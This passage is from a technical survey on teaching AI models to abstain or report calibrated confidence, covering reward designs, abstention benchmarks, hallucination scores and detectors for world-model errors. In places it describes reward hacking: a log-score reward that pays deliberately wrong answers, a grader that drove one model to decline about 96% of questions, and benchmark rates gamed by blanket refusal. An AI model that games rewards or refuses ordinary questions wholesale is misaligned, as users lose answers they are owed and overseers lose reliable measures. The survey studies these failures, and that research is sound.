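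The skill also carried over to school mathematics. On GSM8K, the Llama model trained with R-Tuning declined to answer 91.3% of the problems. The model trained with the three-valued reward declined to answer 2.7% and solved 84.6%, slightly more than the original model.

These models could learn from refusals because they already produced some. Learning from their own current answers also seems to matter. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers, reduced the average error rate with retrieved documents from the original model's 54.1% to 51.1%, while the three-valued reward reduced it to 18.8%.

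Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for declining. A reward of a sets the confidence threshold for answering at (1 + a)/2, so rewards of –0.5, 0 and +0.5 correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. On CRAG with documents, the models trained with these rewards declined 15%, 24% and 34% of questions and answered 27%, 19% and 16% wrongly. Wei and colleagues conclude that zero works best, but they judge the models by correct minus wrong answers, which gives no credit for declining. If a refusal were worth half a point to the user, the model trained with +0.5 would score 51.6 points per 100 questions, against 49.2 for the model trained with zero.

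The method depends heavily on the grader. When Wei and colleagues switched from a language-model grader to a simple rule-based checker, the trained model declined to answer about 96% of questions and got almost none right. A likely reason is that the checker rejected correct answers in unexpected wording, so answering would earn less reward on average than declining.

### Rewards for honest confidence

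A refusal reveals only which side of a threshold the model is on. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead trained a model to give an answer together with its confidence q, a number between 0 and 1. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), uses

R = c – (q – c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which meteorologists have used since 1950 to grade forecasts.

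If an answer is right with probability p, the average reward is

p – p(1 – q)² – (1 – p)q²

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives q = p, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. The average reward is then p – p(1 – p), or p². This grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Neither part works alone. If the reward were only the Brier term, an honest model would earn –p(1 – p), which is zero both for a certainly correct answer and for a deliberately wrong one with 0% confidence. Adding the reward for correctness removes this loophole, but not if one also replaces the Brier term with the log score. An honest model then earns

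p + p ln p + (1 – p) ln(1 – p)

which is –0.19 at p = 50%. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, so it pays better whenever the model's best answer is less than about 65% likely to be right.

According to Wei and colleagues, SaySelf (2024) uses a Brier reward, while Rewarding Doubt (2026) uses a logarithmic one, and neither has a separate term for correctness. Damani and colleagues warn that such rewards can harm accuracy, especially in larger models that learn to exploit the lack of a correctness term.

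Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with a set of paragraphs, from which they had removed none, one or both of the two relevant ones. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence.

| Model | HotpotQA, accuracy | HotpotQA, calibration error | Six other tests, accuracy | Six other tests, calibration error |
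|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated calibration error on its training task, with little loss of accuracy. Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

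An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tests is still large. Damani and colleagues also found that the model may assign high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. A model trained with RLCR alone never declines to answer, so someone must add a confidence threshold below which it does.

### What ordinary training does to caution

OpenAI's 2023 finding that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning was an early sign of a general problem. Like the single-outcome version of total variation, a reward of 1 point for each correct prediction pushes the door model's 90% for "opens" at the iron door to 100%. A penalty for wrong predictions doesn't change this, because always naming the more likely outcome still earns the most points. The model's probabilities then describe a strategy for earning points rather than how often the door opens.

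Damani and colleagues rewarded one model only for correctness, and its calibration errors on the two groups of tests, 0.37 and 0.46, equaled its error rates. A model that claimed roughly 100% confidence in every answer would get the same result. The model's stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

*AbstentionBench* measured how reasoning training affects refusals, using over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. It compared two models finetuned to reason step by step with the versions they started from. The share of unanswerable questions on which the models abstained fell by 24% on average after finetuning, and it fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects of the training. When mathematics problems lacked necessary information, the models often invented it.

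These two models learned mainly from written examples of reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate reinforcement learning. *AbstentionBench* comes closer to doing so with Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved during finetuning on examples and on human preferences, then got worse during reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers. But on problems with missing context, abstention had already dropped sharply in the first stage.

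Longer reasoning raised accuracy but left abstention unchanged or made it worse in the two open reasoning models, with mixed results for OpenAI's o1. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but left it out of the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models can internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to say so. A reward for the final answer alone provides no incentive to report that doubt.

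*AbstentionBench* tested models from 2024 and early 2025 and used a language model with 88% accuracy to judge their replies. Later models do not all follow the same trend, since newer agents changed in opposite directions on *AgentAbstain*.

### Recent scores on difficult facts

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of difficult factual questions, uses a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. Artificial Analysis, the company that runs it, defines the main score on a scale from –100 to 100, with no penalty for declining to answer and a score of 0 for equally many correct and wrong answers. The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all questions the model didn't answer correctly.

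*AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that only three leading models scored above zero when the benchmark appeared in November 2025. GPT-5 and Grok 4 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81% and Grok 4 had one of 64%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, had the lowest rate at launch, 28% (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

BB.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5.5 an overall score of 20 and Opus 4.7 a score of 26. These figures imply that GPT-5.5 answered 37% of all questions wrongly and declined 6%. Opus 4.7 would have answered about 46% correctly and 20% wrongly, and declined the rest.

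GPT-5.5 scores higher than Opus 4.7 if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about two thirds of a point, and lower if the penalty is larger. With a penalty of 3 points, both would score below zero.

By autumn 2026, the top scores listed by Artificial Analysis had risen to 44 for GPT-6 Astra and 43 for Claude Fable 5.1. The benchmark has since moved to version 1.1, so the scores may not be strictly comparable with earlier ones. Fable 5.1 also had the highest accuracy, 67%. If the score is still the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the model answered about 24% of the questions wrongly and declined 9%. Its hallucination rate would then be about 73%, which would mean that it still usually guesses when it doesn't know the answer and that much of its high score comes from knowing more.

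### Whose threshold, and whose probability

No single penalty suits every use. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of a lift. They also acknowledge that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question. In ordinary use, a model may therefore have to infer the stakes, and a test with stated penalties doesn't measure that ability. A rule with only three grades also doesn't reward useful intermediate answers, such as "probably in autumn" for a birthday.

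The hallucination rate is also easy to game by refusing to answer. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the lowest rate on the autumn list, at 1%. A model can reach such a rate either by declining nearly every question it doesn't know the answer to or by declining nearly every question it gets. The main score guards against this better because a model that always declines gets 0, but at launch a score of 0 would have beaten all but three of the leading models. Tests that pair valid tasks with invalid ones, as *AgentAbstain* does, expose blanket refusal more directly.

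A more basic problem is that the threshold rule depends only on the chance of being right, not on why that chance is low. Suppose the door model can decline and trains on the three recorded pairs with a penalty of 3. It should decline to predict the result of pushing the wooden door, because either prediction is right only half the time. It should predict "opens" for the other two pairs, where that prediction is right 90% of the time.

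In an additive model, the preference for "opens" over declining at the fourth pair, the key and the iron door, equals the sum of the preferences at the two 90% pairs minus the preference at the coin flip. The first two are positive and the last is negative, so the result is larger than any of the three. The model would therefore decline at the coin flip, where it has plenty of data, and favour answering most strongly at the fourth pair. A grader who knew that the door had no keyhole could correct this by penalising every prediction for that pair, but only if the pair came up in training.

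## Architectures that can signal missing knowledge

A penalty for wrong answers did not stop the door model from answering about the key and the iron door. Engineers can also change what the network outputs or add a component that estimates whether a prediction is likely to be right.

### What softmax leaves out

Softmax keeps only the differences between logits. If the logits for "opens" and "stays shut" are (4, 4) for one input and (–6, –6) for another, softmax gives each outcome a 50% probability in both cases, although the first pair might reflect strong support for both outcomes and the second weak support for either.

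One could read the overall level before softmax removes it, using ln Σ_j exp(z_j). This is 4.69 for the first vector and –5.31 for the second. Its negative is the energy score, which engineers use to flag unfamiliar inputs. But cross-entropy doesn't depend on the level either, so training gives it no fixed meaning. In a two-output door model that starts with all terms at zero, every update raises one logit exactly as much as it lowers the other. The trained model then gives these values:

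| Pair | Logits | ln Σ exp(z) |
|---|---|---|
| Push, wooden door | 0 and 0 | 0.69 |
| Push, iron door | +1.10 and –1.10 | 1.20 |
| Key, wooden door | +1.10 and –1.10 | 1.20 |
| Key, iron door | +2.20 and –2.20 | 2.21 |

By this measure, the only pair without data has the strongest support.

Entmax, a family of replacements for softmax, can give an outcome a probability of exactly zero. Its simplest sparse member, sparsemax, subtracts a threshold τ from every score and replaces negative results with zero:

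p_k = max(z_k – τ, 0)

The program sets τ so that the probabilities add up to 100%. With two outcomes whose scores differ by g, the higher one gets (1 + g)/2, or 100% once g reaches 1. Such a model can give the melting door zero probability without truncation. Cross-entropy would be infinite if an outcome with zero probability occurred, so engineers use a different loss, and the training is no longer maximum likelihood. The derivative of this loss with respect to each score is still the predicted probability minus the observed one. Training therefore lowers the score of an unused "undefined" output only until its probability reaches zero.

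Sparsemax still assigns all the probability to the listed outcomes, and adding a constant to every score only moves τ, leaving the probabilities unchanged. An additive door model trained this way learns a score gap of 0 for pushing the wooden door and 0.8 for each of the two 90% pairs. For the key and the iron door, the gap is 0.8 + 0.8 − 0 = 1.6, so the model predicts "opens" with 100% probability.

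### Scores that need not add up

An energy-based model gives each combination of state, action and outcome an energy E(s, a, s′), which is low when the three are compatible. The energies for one state-action pair need not sum to a fixed total, so every outcome can have a high energy. Whether this happens depends on the loss. Maximising the likelihood of the outcome given the state and action does not determine it, because a constant added to all the energies for one pair cancels, as it does in softmax.

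The level becomes meaningful if the model has to explain complete records, including which actions people chose:

p(s, a, s′) = exp(–E(s, a, s′)) / Z

The constant Z is a sum over every possible combination, so raising the probability of recorded pairs lowers the probability of the others. A sufficiently flexible model would give the key and the iron door a probability near zero. But this model can interpolate too. If it treats the choice of door and the choice of action as independent, it gives the pair a probability of 1/3 × 1/3, or 11%. That is half the probability it gives to pushing the iron door, which people did in a third of the records.

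The main difficulty is computing the normalizing constant Z. Nobody can sum over every possible image, so engineers have to approximate Z or find a training method that avoids it.

### High likelihood for unfamiliar images

In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed training a density model of the inputs alongside a classifier and making no prediction for inputs with low density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this approach can fail badly. They trained Glow, an invertible network that computes exact densities, on one set of images and tested it on another. The table shows the average number of bits per pixel value; lower numbers mean higher likelihood.

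| Training images | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |

Each colour image has 3,072 pixel values, so the log-likelihood of house numbers was higher by about 3,300 bits per image. The same pattern appeared in a variational autoencoder, which generates images from a compressed code, and in a model that predicts pixels one at a time. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to animals and vehicles.

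Nalisnick and colleagues trace the result to the spread of the pixel values. If a model treats a pixel value as Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the average log-density of data with the same mean and variance v is

–½ ln(2π) – v/2

Data with a variance of 0.25 score 0.375 nats higher per value than the training data, whose variance is 1. Images of house numbers have roughly the same average colours as CIFAR-10 images but vary less. Greying the images, which shrinks their variance, raised their likelihood further.

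The Gaussian example also shows how a model can fit its data perfectly and still assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar inputs than to that data. With 3,072 independent values, the density is highest at the all-zero image, but almost every random draw lies about 55 standard deviations away from it because there is so little volume near the centre. A detector could flag likelihoods that are unusually high as well as unusually low, but it would miss unfamiliar images whose likelihoods are similar to those of the training data.

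Nalisnick and colleagues' derivation uses an approximation they call crude and applies only to a restricted version of Glow. Later papers kept the warning but broadened the explanation. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes the favoured images as often "simpler" than the training set, and includes energy-based models trained by maximum likelihood among those affected. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) recommends checking likelihood-based detectors against a plain multivariate Gaussian. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) suggests that the problem might be fundamental.

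### Disagreement and distance

Nalisnick and colleagues also averaged the likelihoods of five Glow models with different starting values, and the result hardly changed. Ensembles are more useful for measuring how much their members disagree. If M models predict p_1 to p_M and their average is p̄, the entropy of the average splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + (1/M) Σ_m KL(p_m ‖ p̄)

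The first part is the uncertainty within each model and the second is the disagreement between them. In an ensemble of the additive door model and the lookup table, both models predict 50% for a push on the wooden door, so the entropy is 0.69 nats and the disagreement is zero. For the key and the iron door, the additive model predicts 98.8% and the lookup table predicts 50%, and disagreement accounts for 0.19 of the 0.57 nats of entropy. The ensemble can therefore distinguish a pair with a well-recorded 50% outcome from a pair without data, which a single softmax cannot do.

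Disagreement among ensemble members reveals a gap in the data only if the members fill that gap differently. Two lookup tables with different random starting values would disagree about the fourth pair, because training never changes that cell. Additive models would agree, so MOReL's disagreement test would miss the pair. Larger ensembles also need more computation and memory, because each member is trained, stored and run separately.

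An epinet imitates an ensemble with one large network and a small one attached to it. The small network takes the large one's internal features and a random vector as input, and adds a correction to the logits. Each random vector produces a different prediction. Part of the correction comes from a fixed random function, which the trainable part learns to cancel where there are data. Suppose it cancels the function at the recorded door pairs but leaves a random term with a standard deviation of 3 in the log-odds of the fourth pair. Predictions one standard deviation below and above the additive model's are then 80% and 99.9%. Running the small network repeatedly takes little compute, but how much the predictions disagree depends partly on the scale an engineer chose for the random function.

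SNGP, short for spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process, makes confidence depend on distance from the data. Engineers limit how much each layer can stretch differences between inputs, so that distances inside the network stay related to distances between inputs. They then replace the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, which returns a logit m and a variance v that grows away from the training examples. A common way to combine them is

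adjusted logit = m / √(1 + πv/8)

With the additive model's logit of 4.39, a variance of 10 lowers the probability of "opens" to 88%, and a variance of 100 lowers it to 67%. Very large variances move it toward 50%, the same probability as for the coin flip, so a planner should also receive the variance v.

SNGP needs only one network and one pass, but engineers have to constrain the layers during training and store a covariance matrix for the last one. It also needs a suitable measure of distance. If the inputs are only labels for the door and the action, the fourth pair, which has no data, differs from pushing the iron door by one label, and so does pushing the wooden door. The fourth pair is then no more isolated than the others. Attention also makes distances harder to control because its weights can change abruptly.

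Researchers first demonstrated entmax, SNGP and epinets between 2019 and 2021 on networks far smaller than today's leading language models, so those results don't establish how well the methods work at current scale. Two experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested newer signals on transformer world models that were also modest in size.

### A confidence output for video

Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, trained a video model to estimate which parts of its own output are wrong. Their method, C³, uses a diffusion transformer that receives a camera image and a robot's planned actions and predicts the latents of the coming frames. A second transformer, the probe, reads the first one's internal features. For each number x̂ in the predicted latent, it outputs

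q̂ = P(|x̂ – x*| ≤ ε)

where x* is the true value and ε is the largest error that still counts as accurate. The program converts these probabilities into a coloured map over each frame.

The recorded videos supply the correct answers, so nobody has to label errors by hand. Mei and colleagues trained the probe with the Brier score or cross-entropy, both of which are lowest on average when the predicted probability matches the true one. The probe's loss does not update the video model, whose picture quality stayed practically the same. One version of the probe works for a single fixed ε, another sorts errors into bins, and the most flexible lets the user choose ε for each prediction.

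All three versions were fairly well calibrated on Bridge, a robot dataset. On DROID, a more varied dataset, the flexible version had a calibration error of 0.07 on average and 0.17 in the worst group of predictions. It tended to be too cautious when ε was very small.

Calibration alone isn't enough for a user to know which parts of a video to distrust, since even a door model that always returns 77% can be calibrated. The correlation between confidence and error is a more direct measure, and it was weak. On Bridge it was –0.37 for the fixed version and –0.17 for the flexible one, where –1 would be ideal. The version with bins had a positive correlation, which changed to –0.13 when Mei and colleagues left out the bins for large errors because they had too few examples.

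To test unfamiliar situations, Mei and colleagues recorded 50 trajectories with a real robot arm, ten for each of five changes: new background objects, unusual lighting, extra clutter, new target objects, and a towel or toy attached to the gripper. The maps marked many of the model's hallucinations. For example, when the lighting was extreme, the model recoloured the scene to resemble its training data, and the probe gave low confidence to the altered areas. They report only a very small drop in calibration. This is encouraging, but the maps and calibration plots do not measure how reliably the probe separates unfamiliar scenes from familiar ones.

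They thought a full ensemble would take too much compute, so they compared C³ with a less demanding substitute, which generates several videos with the same model and measures how much they differ. This variation had a correlation of 0.42 with the error, compared with –0.36 for C³'s confidence. The signs differ because variation measures uncertainty. Repeated generation was thus at least as informative, but C³ needs only one video. Repeated generation also responds to real randomness in the outcome, as does Hansen and Wang's comparison of random seeds.

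Mei and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee behind C³ holds only for the training distribution. An additive probe for the door model, for example, would also have no data for the key and the iron door together. It would repeat the model's mistake by giving the prediction "opens" a 98.8% chance of being right.

### Testing whether a predicted state is possible

*World Models That Know When They Don't Know* defines an error by its size, while *MEND* defines it by whether the predicted state could occur. Let R(z, a) be the set of states that can follow state z after action a. A prediction outside this set is a hallucination, even if it is numerically close to the truth. When several outcomes are possible, a prediction can be far from what happened and still be in the set.

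The detector starts from Bayes' rule:

p(z′ | z, a) ∝ p(z′ | z) · p(a | z, z′)

The first factor measures whether z′ can follow z under any action, and the second measures whether the action fits the change. The main version of MEND uses only the first. It computes the score of this density, which is the direction in which ln p(z′ | z) rises fastest, rather than the density itself. The normalising constant does not depend on z′, so it drops out of the score. This removes the main computational burden of an energy-based model. A small transformer learns the score by removing noise from real next states, much as a diffusion model does.

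Suppose the world model predicts 0.5 for the swing door that ends up at –1 or +1. At MEND's detection noise level of 0.39, the best estimate of the clean position is tanh(0.5/0.39²), or 0.997, so the score points strongly towards +1. The program uses the score's length to detect an error and its direction to correct the prediction. For image latents, it also examines the score separately for each patch to locate the error.

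If the door swung to –1, this correction moves the prediction further from the truth. A prediction of exactly +1 would not be flagged, because +1 is a possible position. *MEND* acknowledges that the score can remove the part of an error that leads away from the possible states, but not the part that leads from one possible state to another.

The paper tested the method on a frozen world model in two simulated navigation tasks. It counted predictions with an error above the median as wrong. The detection score in the table is the probability that a wrong prediction gets a stronger alarm than a correct one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

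| | Wall | PointMaze |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, MEND | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Detection, single Gaussian | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Average error removed by one correction | 6.4% | 3.0% |
| Predictions improved | 98.5% | 99.5% |

The correction almost always helped, but only a little. During rollouts in the Wall task, the program had to repeat the correction at every step, and the benefit shrank from 8.2% after one step to 3.5% after nine. The added network is small, with about 10 million parameters, and takes roughly half as much computation as one step of the world model. Training it requires no labelled errors, but the program uses some predictions known to be correct to set the alarm's scale.

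Information about the action did not improve detection. A detector based on the second factor scored 0.49, no better than chance. *MEND* suggests this is because the world model also receives the action, so even its wrong predictions tend to look consistent with the action. This is a serious gap, because a detector that ignores the action cannot catch the wrong prediction that an iron door opens after someone "used a key".

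### Checking the precondition first

A program can avoid this problem by checking whether the action is possible before it predicts an outcome. For the key, the rule might be

can_use_key(door) = has_keyhole(door) AND holding_key

If the rule is false, the program reports that the action is impossible and never calls the door model. If it is true, the model predicts the outcome. The program can return "unknown" when it has no information about the keyhole. Unlike HALT and the [IDK] token, this rule distinguishes missing knowledge from impossibility. But both the rule and the fact about the keyhole have to come from outside the log.

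One possible source is a language model. In *TESS*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 write two Python functions for each type of action in VirtualHome, a simulated household. One checks whether the action's precondition holds, and the other updates the list of objects and their relations to show the action's effect. GPT-4.1 wrote the functions once for the whole experiment, so the planner could check thousands of actions without calling a language model for each.

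On average, the planner started with 175,800 possible actions. Keeping only those that involved objects relevant to the task left 83, and the precondition functions cut these to 4. A language model then removed actions that were possible but unhelpful, which left 2. The complete system solved 71% of tasks with unfamiliar objects, compared with 48% for the best other method that did not finetune a model. This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the preconditions.

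Karpodinis and Kalles (2026), in *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-Generated Procedural Knowledge for Virtual Laboratory Planning*, instead inferred rules from examples, asking a language model for 250 for each piece of equipment in a virtual laboratory. Each example gives a state, an action, the next state, and a judgment of whether the action was valid. A program looks for conditions that nearly all valid examples share. It labels a rule strong if the examples also show that the alternatives fail, and weak if they do not. For drawing liquid with an electronic pipette, it found that the bottle must be open, the pipette empty and the power on.

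The prompts asked for invalid examples because successes alone are not enough to learn a precondition. The door log has no invalid attempts, and every recorded use of a key involved the wooden door, so the method would propose "the door must be wooden" as a weak rule. This rule would correctly rule out using a key on the iron door, but it would also wrongly rule out using one on a steel door with a keyhole. If the examples also described keyholes and included failed attempts on doors without them, the method could find the right condition.

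### When the rule is wrong

A rule that omits a condition lets the program query the outcome model about an impossible action. Without the keyhole condition, the door model would again predict 98.8%. Xu and colleagues found such omissions in the generated functions for VirtualHome, which allowed the agent to operate an object with both hands full, open a running dishwasher, and switch on an appliance that was not plugged in. When they supplied the correct goals, the planner solved 82.0% of tasks with the generated functions and 92.5% with the simulator's own rules. With the simulator's rules and unlimited search, it solved all of them.

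A rule can also be too strict. In the virtual laboratory, it was possible to pour water from a full pipette into a flask that already contained water, but the language model judged it valid only about 6 times out of 20, so a majority vote would have forbidden it. The program avoids some of these mistakes by setting aside cases with mixed evidence, and its final rule for pouring did not require an empty flask. But it would not catch an error that the language model made consistently.

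Karpodinis and Kalles report 75 rules for six main objects, and 41 of those rules were weak. For the magnetic stirrer, which interacts with several other objects, 26 of 31 were weak. The current prototype treats weak and strong rules alike, so a planner might forbid an action because of a condition that the examples never tested.

Xu and colleagues propose running expert plans or random actions in the environment and comparing the results with the generated functions. Expert plans are a poor test for missing conditions, because experts seldom try actions such as opening a running dishwasher. Random actions could reveal both kinds of error, provided the program also tries some actions that its own rules forbid.
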